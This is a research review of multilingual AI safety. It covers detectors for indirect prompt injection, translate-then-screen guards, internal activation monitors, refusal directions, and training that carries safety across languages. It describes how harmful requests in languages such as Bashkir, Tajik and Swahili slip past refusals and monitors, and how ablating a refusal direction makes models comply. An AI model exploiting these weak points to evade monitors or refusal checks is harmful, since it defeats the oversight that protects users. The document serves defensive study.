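Most text guards screen for harmful requests, but an injection may look harmless. In *MIPIAD*, Muhtadi and Tazwar (2026) built a detector for indirect injections in English and Bangla (Bengali). They machine-translated attack instructions and ordinary documents, including emails, tables and code, and inserted the instructions at the start, middle or end of the documents. The test attacks came from different categories than the training attacks.

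The detector combines two probabilities:

p = α × p_model + (1 − α) × p_text

A small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters supplies p_model. A simpler classifier supplies p_text from counts of short character sequences, giving more weight to rare ones. Muhtadi and Tazwar chose the weight α on validation data.

| | Injections caught | False alarms | F1 gap between English and Bangla |
|---|---|---|---|
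| Qwen model alone | 97.9% | 53% | 6.8 points |
| Combined detector | 89.2% | 11% | 5.2 points |

The false-alarm rates follow from the paper's precision figures. Adding the character counts made the detector far more usable, but it would still flag about one harmless document in nine. The character counts alone reached an F1 of 77, even on new categories of attack, which suggests that the artificial injections share telltale wording. Muhtadi and Tazwar acknowledge that machine translation may add further clues, so the detector could do worse on injections written by Bangla speakers.

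To see whether detection prevents attacks, Muhtadi and Tazwar put the detector in front of seven language models. When it flagged a document, the system added a warning in both languages instead of blocking the document. The average attack success rate fell from 31% to 21% in English and from 26% to 20% in Bangla. For Qwen3.5-9B, it fell by 30 points in English but only 12 in Bangla, which they attribute to Bangla attacks that evade the detector. However, with the same detector, Qwen3-8B benefited slightly more in Bangla than in English. The difference therefore more likely comes from how each model responds to the warning. Blocking flagged documents would remove the uncertainty about that response, but users would lose every document flagged by mistake.

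Before the assistant can use a document, the Qwen detector has to process it. Muhtadi and Tazwar limited the detector's input to 256 tokens, which is shorter than many emails. Bangla words usually break into more tokens than English words, so the same limit would cover less of a Bangla document, and the detector might miss an injection near the end.

### Translating into English first

A developer who already has a good English guard can translate everything into English and screen the translation. In *Translate, then Detect*, Bell, Sánchez and colleagues (2025) tested this on human-written, human-labeled toxic and hateful posts in 17 languages. They compared the best combination of translator and English classifier with the best classifier that reads the original language.

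Translation had the higher AUROC in 13 of 16 languages when the direct classifier had not been trained on the same kind of data, but in only three of seven when it had. The comparison slightly favors translation because its result is the best of many combinations, which gives it more chances to score high by luck. Translation still had the higher AUROC in 12 of 16 languages when the team held the classifier fixed.

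Translating first helped more for languages with more text online and better translation, so it helps least in the languages where direct classifiers have the least training data. Mistranslation is also a risk. The guard checks the English version while the chatbot answers the original, so the guard may let a harmful request through if the translation softens it.

Another problem with using a language model as the translator is that it sometimes refuses to translate toxic text, and a classifier that sees only the refusal may label the text harmless. Bell and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on translation, which reduced refusals in every language but lowered the pipeline's AUROC in six of the 17, mostly languages with less available text. A language model might also follow an injected instruction instead of translating it. Bell and colleagues didn't test any attacks. The closest evidence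 is from MAPS, where translating an agent's input into English closed about half of the gap in attack success.

Translation also adds delay, because the guard can't finish until the translation is done. This may not matter much for a short chat message, but an agent that reads long web pages would have to wait for a translation of each one. Bell and colleagues report AUROCs rather than error rates at a fixed threshold, so their results don't show how many false alarms such a system would raise.

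## What different languages share inside a model

A chatbot's own layers may already partly translate a request into English. Studies of multilingual models suggest that when texts in different languages have the same meaning, their activations are quite different in the early layers, become more alike in the middle layers and diverge again near the end. If so, a monitor trained on English should transfer best to other languages when it reads the middle layers. But the overlap is only partial, and it seems weaker for languages the model handles poorly.

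### The three-stage picture

On this account, the first layers do processing specific to the input language, such as joining word fragments into words. The middle layers mostly represent what the text means, in a space that languages largely share. The last layers turn the result into words in the output language. The transitions between these stages are gradual and occur at different layers in different models.

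In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran 5,260 English sentences and their professional Chinese translations through four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. At every layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the last-token activations of each sentence and its translation. Unrelated sentences can also have fairly similar activations, so they subtracted the average similarity of unrelated pairs. Translations had more similar activations than unrelated sentences did, most clearly in the middle layers.

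The team also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to an earlier layer to see which word that layer is closest to producing. They gave Llama 3 the beginnings of 1,000 Chinese passages and compared how likely the next Chinese word and its English translation were at each layer. In the early layers, neither was more likely than chance. From layer 17 until layer 31 of 32, the English word was more likely than the Chinese one.

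In Baichuan-2, a model trained mainly on Chinese, the pattern reversed, and the middle layers were closer to Chinese even when the input was English. BLOOM, which was trained on a more balanced mix of languages, showed no dominant language, though its middle layers still represented translations of the same text similarly. The shared space therefore seems to be closest to whichever language dominates the training data.

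### Whether the middle layers work in English

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) used the logit lens on four larger models as they wrote in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. They checked whether each word's English equivalent had appeared in an earlier layer. In Mandarin, the English equivalent had appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B, which covers the most languages of the four. It usually appeared more often for nouns and verbs than for grammatical words.

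They also tested steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to push its output toward a topic. They used example sentences in each language to compute vectors for 72 target words. A vector succeeded if the model used the target word in the requested language and the text stayed coherent. English vectors worked best, even better than vectors from the language the model was writing in.

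This result is encouraging for English-trained monitors, because a direction found in English text had the intended effect in other languages. However, the experiment changed the model's activations along that direction, while a monitor only measures them. It doesn't show that activations vary as strongly along that direction for ordinary Dutch text as for English text, and it included no language with as little training text as Swahili.

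Schut and colleagues conclude that models make key decisions in a space closest to English. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) gives a somewhat different account. It traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features (activation patterns that researchers can match to concepts) in the multilingual parts of the computation, 20 were active in all three languages. When the researchers replaced the "antonym" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language it was using, although the synonym features had to be set to six times their normal strength.

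English still had a special role, since the shared features for "large" often had stronger direct connections to English words than to French or Chinese ones. This could explain the logit lens results, because a concept that belongs to no particular language would look English if its strongest connections were to English words.

Sharing also seems to increase with model size. The proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Results from small open models may therefore understate how much the largest current models share.

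How much languages share also depends on the length of the text. In preliminary work in *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) compared English paragraphs with their French versions and found more shared features in the last sentence than in the first. They think the model builds a fuller representation as it processes the text. Its representations of a one-line request might therefore differ more across languages than those of a long conversation.

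### Getting into and out of the shared space

*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (Tezuka and Inoue, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that some languages only partly join the shared space. The paper plots Llama 3 8B's activations at each layer for the same 1,000 questions in English, Dutch, Italian, Japanese and Korean. The activations formed separate clusters by language in the first layers, moved together toward the middle and separated again at the end. Dutch and Italian stayed near English throughout, but Japanese and Korean did not fully merge with the others even in the middle layers. Japanese and Korean both have far more text online than Swahili, so a language's similarity to English seems to matter as well as the amount of training data.

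Tezuka and Inoue then looked for the neurons that move a text into the shared space. A neuron is a unit in a layer that, when active, adds its own fixed vector to a token's activations. They scored each neuron by how much closer its vector moved a sentence to the average position of the shared space. Switching off the top 1,000 neurons, about 0.2% of the model's total, sharply reduced how much more similar translations were to each other than unrelated sentences were. Switching off 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect.

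These transfer neurons differ somewhat between languages. Of all the neurons selected for Dutch or Italian, 75% were selected for both, compared with 39% for Japanese and Dutch. A language with little training text might have a less effective set, but the study didn't include any such language.

Qian and Scherrer (2026) give more precise timing in *Language Defaults Before Content*. They used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes. They chose reading questions that Gemma 3 4B mostly answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. They copied a single vector, at the last token of the prompt, from the successful run into the failing one.

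Copying the vector at layer 16 gave 22% accuracy, about what guessing among four options would give, while copying it at layer 17 gave 71%. A vector from a different question never raised accuracy much above chance, so the copied vector must have carried information about the specific question. In translation tests on the same model, a general push toward English appeared at layers 15 and 16, the content at layer 17, and the final choice of language at around layer 24 of 34. Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same order at different depths.

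Many monitors read only the last token before the answer. In Gemma, content that could change the answer didn't appear at that token until halfway through the model, although earlier layers may have held it at other tokens.

Two other studies found a similar pattern across layers. *LinguaMap* (2026) compared internal representations of *Multilingual MMLU* questions in Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese with those of the English versions. The representations became more similar in the early layers, stayed similar in the middle layers and diverged in the final layers. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) examined models that send each token to a few of many specialized subnetworks. In the Qwen models, the subnetworks used for Hebrew and English text were most similar in the middle layers.

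### Language stays visible at every layer

The middle layers retain information about the input language. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) ran 400,000 parallel sentences in Spanish, Portuguese and French through Llama 3.2 1B. Even at layer 8 of 16, about 98% or more of the sentences in each language had representations closest to their own language's average. A classifier trained to tell about 200 languages apart had an average F1 of 88 to 91 at every layer. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) reports that linear probes on the larger Llama 3.1 8B identified the language more than 99% of the time from layer 14 onward.

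Martins and Dunn conclude that language remains the main factor organizing the space. That is compatible with shared meaning if each activation vector is roughly a sum of two parts:

h = m + l

Here m depends on the meaning and l on the language. All Spanish sentences have the same l, so they form a cluster. A Spanish sentence and its French translation have the same m. Wu and colleagues found this shared part, m, by comparing translations with unrelated sentences in the same two languages, which largely cancels the effect of l.

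Schut and colleagues tested this idea with questions about capital cities. When they blended the activations for the same question in two languages, accuracy stayed roughly between the accuracies for each language. The sum is still a simplification, since l may vary with a text's topic or style.

### Words in many pieces

Tokenizers often split a word into several tokens, which a model may have to recombine before it can represent the word's meaning. Tokenizer fertility is the average number of tokens per word in a given language. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, illustrate it with the word "nepālī". In Nepali script, the word has six characters, three of which are vowel signs or other marks that Unicode doesn't class as letters. A widely used rule from GPT-2 lets only letters join into words, so it splits this word into six pieces, while a rule that also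 accepts marks keeps it whole.

| Tokenizer | Tokens per word, English | Tokens per word, Nepali |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 2.32 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 | 3.76 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.26 | 6.57 |

More tokenizer training text does little to fix the splitting caused by the GPT-2 rule. When Regmi and colleagues raised the Nepali share of a tokenizer's training data from 5% to 95%, fertility (the average number of tokens per word) changed by only 1.7% under that rule, compared with 33.9% under the rule that accepts marks. *Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) found that script predicted this kind of splitting better than resource level did across 111 languages. Qwen3's tokenizer needs more than four times as many tokens for Hindi as for the same text in English, and about ten times as many for Odia.

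To study how models rebuild words, Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, split English words that normally have their own token and compared the resulting activations with those for the whole word. Information from the earlier pieces moves to the last piece, where the model combines it into a representation of the word. When they split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", Llama 2 7B continued much as it would after the whole word. But when they split it into "advance" and "d", the model predicted endings such as "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun a new word like "draft" or "diet".

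By layer 2 of 32, the model had mostly rebuilt words split into two pieces, and by layer 6 it had mostly rebuilt words split into six. So splitting a word doesn't necessarily stop its meaning from reaching the middle layers. But these were common English words, and a model that has seen little Odia has had fewer examples of how Odia pieces combine. If the model fails to rebuild the word that makes a request harmful, the middle layers receive a vague or wrong meaning, and a monitor there has less to detect.

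There is some evidence that splitting marks from letters directly harms learning. Regmi and colleagues trained small models that differed only in their tokenizers. With the same computing budget, the model whose tokenizer kept marks and letters together was 4.43% better at predicting unseen Nepali text, measured in bits per byte.

### What to expect from a monitor trained on English

If an activation is the sum of a meaning part and a language part, a linear probe's score has a term for each:

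z = w·m + w·l + b

Training on English sets b to suit the English value of w·l. In another language, w·l can be higher or lower, which shifts every score in that language by the same amount. The meaning part can also be weaker, which brings the scores of harmful and harmless texts closer together.

The invented numbers below illustrate both effects. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, and the threshold is 0. Scores in both other languages are shifted by −1, but one language keeps 90% of the English gap between harmful and harmless texts, while the other keeps 30%.

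| | Average score, harmful | Average score, harmless | AUROC | Harmful texts caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.0 | −3.0 | 0.98 | 93% | 7% |
| Well-learned language | 1.7 | −3.7 | 0.97 | 80% | 3% |
| Poorly learned language | −0.1 | −1.9 | 0.74 | 48% | 17% |

Lowering the threshold to −1 fixes most of the problem in the well-learned language, where the probe then catches 91% of harmful texts with 9% false alarms. In the poorly learned language, the same change raises the catch rate to 67% but also raises false alarms to 33%.

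If the three-stage picture is right, probes trained on the middle layers should transfer best. A probe trained on the first layers may learn English word forms, and one trained on the last layers may learn patterns tied to producing English words.

Transfer should also be worse in languages the model knows poorly. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, cut off models' written reasoning on math problems at various points and asked for the answer. Their score mainly counts correct answers that the visible reasoning hadn't yet stated. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.38 in English and 0.08 in Swahili, and a 32-billion-parameter one scored 0.53 and 0.30. Yet across languages, the answers developed through the layers much as they did in English. This fits a shared process with a weaker signal in Swahili, although math ability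 is only indirect evidence about detecting harm.

Even among the middle layers, which one a monitor reads could matter. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) looked for the layers of Llama 3 that best reveal how confident the model should be in its answers. The best layers overlapped partly between related languages and much less between distant ones. A developer who picks a monitor's layer using only English data could therefore pick a poor one for Swahili. Languages whose words break into many pieces may need a somewhat later layer, since the model takes longer to rebuild the words.

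Developers may be able to estimate transfer to a language before collecting any attacks in it. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) tested models that had to apply examples in one language to a task in another. Success tracked the internal alignment of the two languages much more closely than their linguistic similarity, and measuring that alignment required only ordinary translated sentences.

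A high alignment score does not guarantee, however, that a probe will transfer between languages. The score in that study compares how two languages arrange the same set of sentences, but doesn't check whether they use the same directions. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) found substantial alignment even between separate models each trained on only one language, including English with Swahili and English with Amharic. There is no reason to expect a probe trained on one of those models to work on the other, because their activations have no common axes.

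### Shared meaning and safety signals

Most of these experiments used ordinary material, such as quiz questions, encyclopedia passages and parliamentary speeches. A model could represent the general meaning of such texts similarly in two languages but still differ on the narrow distinction that a monitor needs. Suppose that a request and its translation have activation vectors of length 10 and a cosine similarity of 0.98. The distance between the two vectors is √(100 + 100 − 2 × 98) = 2. If harmful and harmless requests also differ by 2 along the probe's direction, translation could shift a harmful request far enough in that direction to make it look harmless.

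A model may also learn safety signals at a different stage of training than general meaning. The Transformer Circuits Thread study found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for specific dangerous subjects, and that these features respond mostly to ordinary text like that used in pretraining. They feed into general "harmful request" features, which respond mainly when a user asks an assistant for something harmful, and lead to refusal. The researchers suggest that the model learns the specific subjects in pretraining and that later fine-tuning connects them to the general features.

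If that is right, fine-tuning in English could also protect other languages, because the connections start from concepts those languages share with English. But a Swahili request might activate the dangerous concept too weakly to trigger the general feature. A monitor that reads the concept could then catch a request that a monitor reading the general feature would miss. The refusal direction, which is closer to the model's decision, could differ between languages in another way.

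Shared meaning is even less of a guarantee that prompt injection defenses will work across languages, because an injected instruction may be harmless in itself. Comparing translated sentences doesn't test whether a model uses the same internal signal in each language for an instruction's source or its conflict with the user's task.

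## Whether the internal signal for refusal is the same in every language

Models that refuse harmful requests in several languages seem to use much the same direction in activation space for each language. Removing the English refusal direction makes them comply in other languages too, and adding it makes them refuse. But in languages such as Bashkir and Tajik, harmful requests seem to activate this direction only weakly, so the model usually answers them. A monitor that measures the refusal direction could miss the same requests.

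### Finding a refusal direction and testing it

Most studies follow a method from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). Researchers run harmful and harmless requests through a model, average the activations of each group at one layer and token, and take the difference:

r = average activation for harmful requests − average activation for harmless requests

If a model had only two activations, with averages of (4, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones, r would be (3, 0).

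This difference might have nothing to do with refusal, for example if the harmful requests were longer. Researchers test this by changing the activations and observing how the model behaves. To remove the direction, they subtract each activation vector's component along r, which turns (5, 2) into (0, 2). If the model then answers requests that it used to refuse, its refusals depended on that component. To add the direction, they shift the activations along r. When the 2024 study did this with 100 harmless instructions, models refused them.

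Like the steering experiments by Schut and colleagues, these tests don't show how strongly ordinary requests activate the direction, which is what a monitor measures.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent harmfulness and refusal at different tokens. Chat systems insert a few formatting tokens between the user's request and the answer. They compared the last token of the request with the last formatting token, using harmful requests the model had answered and harmless ones it had refused.

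At the end of the request, activations for harmful requests that the model answered were closer to those for other harmful requests, so the activations were grouped by harmfulness. At the last formatting token, they were closer to those for harmless requests that the model answered, so they were grouped by whether the model was about to answer or refuse. The harmfulness direction is a difference of means at the end of the request, and the refusal direction comes from the formatting tokens. In Llama 2, the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1.

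Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse, so Zhao and colleagues needed another test to tell them apart. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the allowed answers. For a request about baking a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No". The refusal direction therefore seems to push the model toward negative words, even when those words mean that the request is harmless.

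One commenter objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer, so the test may not show that this direction controls true refusal. In their reply, Zhao and colleagues accepted that the direction's effect may be shallow. They also found that harmfulness directions vary more between kinds of risk than refusal directions do. A monitor built on one average harmfulness direction might therefore miss some kinds of harm.

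The harmfulness signal can still help detect jailbreaks when refusal fails. A detector based on it correctly classified 75% of persuasion jailbreaks against Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B. *HARC* (2026) also starts from the separation between the harmfulness and refusal directions, and fine-tunes models to link them so that the models refuse more reliably when they represent a request as harmful.

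*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a similar split in a model tested in English and several Indic languages. The harm signal was strongest in the middle layers, while the refusal signal grew toward the final layers. The two signals were nearly perpendicular at every layer. The languages shared the harm signal, but the model refused more often in some than in others.

### One direction in 14 languages

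In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built the PolyRefuse dataset to test whether refusal works the same way across languages. It contains harmful prompts from three English benchmarks and harmless ones from Alpaca, with Google translations into 13 other languages. The harmful test set has 572 prompts per language. The team translated non-English answers back into English and used WildGuard to classify them as refusals or compliance.

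Removing the English refusal direction raised compliance in every language and on every model. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, with compliance near or above 90% in the languages where the models normally refuse. Adding a direction brought compliance close to zero in most languages. The directions were roughly parallel across languages, which would explain why a direction from one language works in others.

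However, the models refused at different rates even before any change to their activations. The table shows how often each one complied with harmful requests at that stage, and the silhouette score, which measures how cleanly the harmful and harmless requests separate. A score of 1 means two tight, distant groups, and 0 means the groups overlap.

| | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
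| Llama 3.1 8B, compliance | 1.9% | 3.5% | 11.9% | 10.0% | 82.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, silhouette | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, compliance | 9.6% | 13.5% | 14.9% | 21.0% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, silhouette | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B, compliance | 0.4% | 1.4% | 3.1% | 4.5% | 56.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, silhouette | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

Wang and colleagues argue that models are more vulnerable outside English because they separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly, which weakens the refusal signal. Gemma fits this account, since its silhouette score, a measure of this separation, falls as compliance with harmful requests rises. Llama doesn't fit, because it complies with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German even though its groups are better separated in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues note that the harmful Yoruba requests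 form a compact group, which raises the score. The score also measures separation in every direction, including directions that may have no effect on refusal.

In a more direct experiment, Wang and colleagues found that the activations of harmful requests a model answered lay between those of refused harmful requests and those of harmless ones. They computed the average difference between the answered and refused groups and subtracted it from the activations of the answered requests. The model then refused nearly all of them, so the refusal mechanism still worked, but these requests had not triggered it.

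Wang and colleagues treat Yoruba as an exception, and suggest that it is hard to add or remove refusal in a language where the model has no safety alignment. But in Gemma, removing the English direction raised compliance in Yoruba from 57% to 87%, and adding it lowered compliance from 57% to 28%. The direction clearly affects refusal in Yoruba, though less completely than in the other languages.

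### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in PolyRefuse. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5 14B. With its activations unmodified, the model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

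Such high starting rates create a ceiling effect. Removing the English direction raised compliance by 75 points in Belarusian but only 7 in Tajik, where it could not have risen by more than 8. Ivanova therefore divided each change by the largest possible increase:

Δ = (compliance after removal − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

For the English direction applied to Tajik requests, this gives (0.991 − 0.920) / (1 − 0.920), or 0.89. A value of 1 means all remaining refusals disappeared, 0 means no change, and a negative value means the model refused more often. In the table, each row is the language that supplied the direction and each column is the language of the requests.

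| | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.26 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Ivanova concludes that refusal directions are universal to varying degrees. Directions from languages in which the model refuses at least fairly often transfer broadly, while those from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably affect refusal in any language. This conclusion is a little too strong for Tajik, whose direction raised compliance from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian and from 4.9% to 33.2% in English. However, it had no effect in Tajik itself, and the Bashkir direction had almost no effect in English.

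The correction also magnifies small differences when compliance is already close to 100%. The score of −1.30 for Bashkir reflects a fall in compliance from 87.9% to 72.2%, and the 0.13 for the Belarusian direction is within the margin of error. In Tajik, the whole range from 0 to 1 covers only about 46 of the 572 prompts.

The Bashkir and Tajik directions are probably weak because the model answers almost everything in these languages, so the difference between its average activations for harmful and harmless requests contains little refusal signal. Adding the English direction still cut compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. As in Yoruba, the model can refuse in these languages if something activates the direction.

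The similarity between refusal signals in different languages depends on the layer where it is measured. At the layer Ivanova used for English, the Bashkir direction was nearly perpendicular to the English one. The Bashkir signal was most similar to the English one in later layers, while the Tajik signal was most similar to it in earlier layers. This adds to the evidence that the best layer for a monitor can differ between languages.

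These results come from one model and three languages. Ivanova checked the machine translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and was least confident in the Bashkir ones. Belarusian is closely related to Russian, so its better results may come more from Russian training text than from Belarusian text. The compliance rate also overstates the danger, because 24% of answers in Belarusian counted as compliance but only 16% were successful attacks.

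### How much of the English signal remains

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured how far harmful requests in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi move activations along the English direction. Native speakers corrected machine translations of an English safety dataset, then wrote a second version of the harmful prompts that fitted local culture and ways of speaking. For each language, the team subtracted the average activation of safe prompts from that of harmful ones, which cancels any constant offset between languages. They then calculated how much of the English difference remained:

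retained signal = (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English) × 100%

Suppose the English difference is (10, 0) and the difference in another language is (0.8, 6). The retained signal is 8/100, or 8%. The two groups are still about 6 units apart in the other language, but mostly in a different direction.

The table shows the percentage retained with the corrected translations, at one middle layer.

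| | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.1 | −0.6 | −7.4 | 3.7 |
| Llama | −7.4 | −1.6 | 27.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.2 | 1.0 | −1.1 | 8.6 |

Only Swahili in Llama retained more than 10%. Half of the values are negative, meaning harmful prompts scored lower on average than safe ones along the English direction. The culturally adapted prompts gave similar results (27.7% for Swahili in Llama), so unfamiliar cultural references can't be the main cause.

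Most of the loss comes from a change of direction. The paper's cosines imply that the difference between harmful and safe prompts was 28% to 60% as large as in English, far above the retained percentages. Part of that may reflect differences in topic or wording between the two sets. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* found a comparable reduction in the overall strength of the harm signal, which was 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in Indic languages.

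Oppong and colleagues take their results as strong evidence against a universal representation of harm in these languages. These results don't contradict the removal experiments, which tested whether the direction controls refusal rather than how strongly requests activate it. Oppong and colleagues didn't test whether their English direction causes refusal, and they describe their evidence as correlational. Amharic text also splits into so many tokens that the model's representation of it may be distorted before any safety signal forms.

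The team's behavioral results only partly fit the explanation. Averaged over four models, the probability of starting a standard refusal was 3.6% in Hausa and about 0.2% in each of the other three languages. Yet Hausa retained almost none of the English signal, while Swahili retained the most of any language in the table. These probabilities exclude refusals in unexpected wording or another language, so they may understate how often the models refused.

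A small retained signal does not necessarily make a monitor rank requests badly. AUROC depends on the gap between harmful and harmless scores relative to the spread within each group. If both groups follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, then

AUROC = Φ(gap / (√2 × spread))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. In these invented examples, both of the other languages retain 8% of the English gap:

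| | Gap | Spread | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Another language, narrow spread | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.998 |
| Another language, same spread as English | 0.8 | 2 | 0.61 |

With the narrow spread, the monitor ranks requests in that language almost perfectly. But it catches almost none of the harmful ones if harmless requests average 0 in every language and the threshold is 5, halfway between the English averages for harmless and harmful requests. With the wide spread, the monitor ranks requests only slightly better than chance.

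Oppong and colleagues don't report the spread, so we can't tell from the retained percentage alone which case applies. But they found that a probe trained on English gave harmful Swahili prompts fairly high scores in Mistral, where the retained signal was negative. A probe can use information in directions that a difference of means ignores. Aziz and colleagues measured the ranking directly on PolyRefuse prompts, using a difference of means that they interpret as a harmfulness direction.

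### Training that brings languages together

A developer can try to close the refusal gap by training the model on safety examples in every language. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) tested this in 12 European languages. Training only in English did not make the models safe in the other languages, even for the same categories of harm. Multilingual training could improve safety without lowering scores on a general knowledge test. Safety examples are harder to collect for languages with few speakers or little text, so other researchers have tried to make English training carry over to other languages.

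Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, base the decision to refuse on a layer where meaning matters more than language. Their method has three steps:

1. They run the same requests in several languages through the model and find the layer where activations group most strongly by meaning rather than by language. In seven models, it was 43% to 68% of the way through.
2. They train a small classifier on that layer to separate harmful from harmless requests, using only English, Chinese and Korean.
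3. They train the model to take the classifier's output into account when it answers.

The classifier is in effect an internal monitor whose output the model can use. The table compares LASA with KTO using the same three languages. KTO is an ordinary training method that learns from answers labeled good or bad. Each cell gives the attack success rates in percent, first for MultiJail and then for HarmBench.

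| | Swahili | Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 46 / 58 | 39 / 65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, KTO | 19 / 25 | 9 / 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LASA | 8 / 16 | 5 / 17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 56 / 86 | 27 / 52 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, KTO | 57 / 73 | 11 / 28 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LASA | 13 / 25 | 5 / 16 |

In the headline result, LASA cut Llama's average rate over ten languages from 24.7% to 2.8%. But KTO alone cut it to 4.4%, so most of the improvement came from extra safety training. LASA's advantage is much clearer for Qwen in Swahili, where KTO had little effect.

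The choice of layer mattered. With the classifier at the last layer, Llama's average rate was 8.0%, worse than with KTO alone. The classifier's accuracy in Swahili also rose with the model's general ability in Swahili before leveling off, so the method probably can't help much in a language the model barely understands. Yang and colleagues found that the method works less well when the harm is only implied. On emoji prompts whose meaning the model had to infer, attacks succeeded 11% of the time with LASA and 4% with the best ordinary method.

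Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, change the activations themselves so that translations of a prompt point in the same direction. They add a "multilingual consistency" penalty to ordinary safety training in English. It requires translated prompts but no answers in the other languages. During training, they take one vector for each translation, scale it to length 1 and put the vectors into a matrix. The matrix's singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, show how much of it lies along each of several perpendicular directions. If all the vectors lie on one line, only σ₁ is above zero. The penalty is

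L = −log( e^(σ₁/T) / Σ e^(σⱼ/T) )

where T is a constant that controls how strongly the penalty responds to differences between the singular values. With two languages and T = 1, perpendicular vectors have singular values of 1 and 1, and the penalty is 0.69. At a cosine of 0.6, the values are 1.26 and 0.63, and the penalty falls to 0.43. If the vectors point in the same direction, the values are 1.41 and 0, and the penalty is 0.22.

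The table shows the percentage of Qwen2.5 7B's answers that were safe.

| | English | Bengali | Swahili | Pashto | Kurdish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 93 | 53 | 6 | 21 | 12 |
| English safety training | 99 | 71 | 7 | 30 | 17 |
| With the consistency penalty | 99 | 95 | 93 | 91 | 97 |

The improvement is too large to be noise, but the 94% rate of unsafe Swahili answers may overstate how unsafe the original model was. On MultiJail, Bu and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 31% for the same model in Swahili, while Yang and colleagues measured 56%. Differences in prompts and scoring therefore account for part of the apparent gap.

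The benefit extended to five languages that were not in the consistency training. Their average attack success rate on MultiJail was 8.1% originally, 3.6% after English training and 0.5% with the penalty. Javanese was the only low-resource language among them, and the model was already fairly safe in all five, so this is weak evidence about a language like Bashkir.

Forcing languages together can also erase useful differences between them. Qwen's score on a multilingual knowledge test fell from 55.2 to 52.7, though its English score hardly changed and Gemma's multilingual score rose. Bu and colleagues applied the penalty at the last layer, where it improved safety most. Applying it in the middle layers improved safety less but preserved more of Qwen's multilingual ability.

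Consistency training was less effective on models that process images as well as text. *One Anchor for All* (2026) reports that attacks on a Gemma model still succeeded about 10.6% of the time after this training. With the paper's own method, which uses English safety data to update only the neurons that matter for safety across languages, the rate was about 6%.

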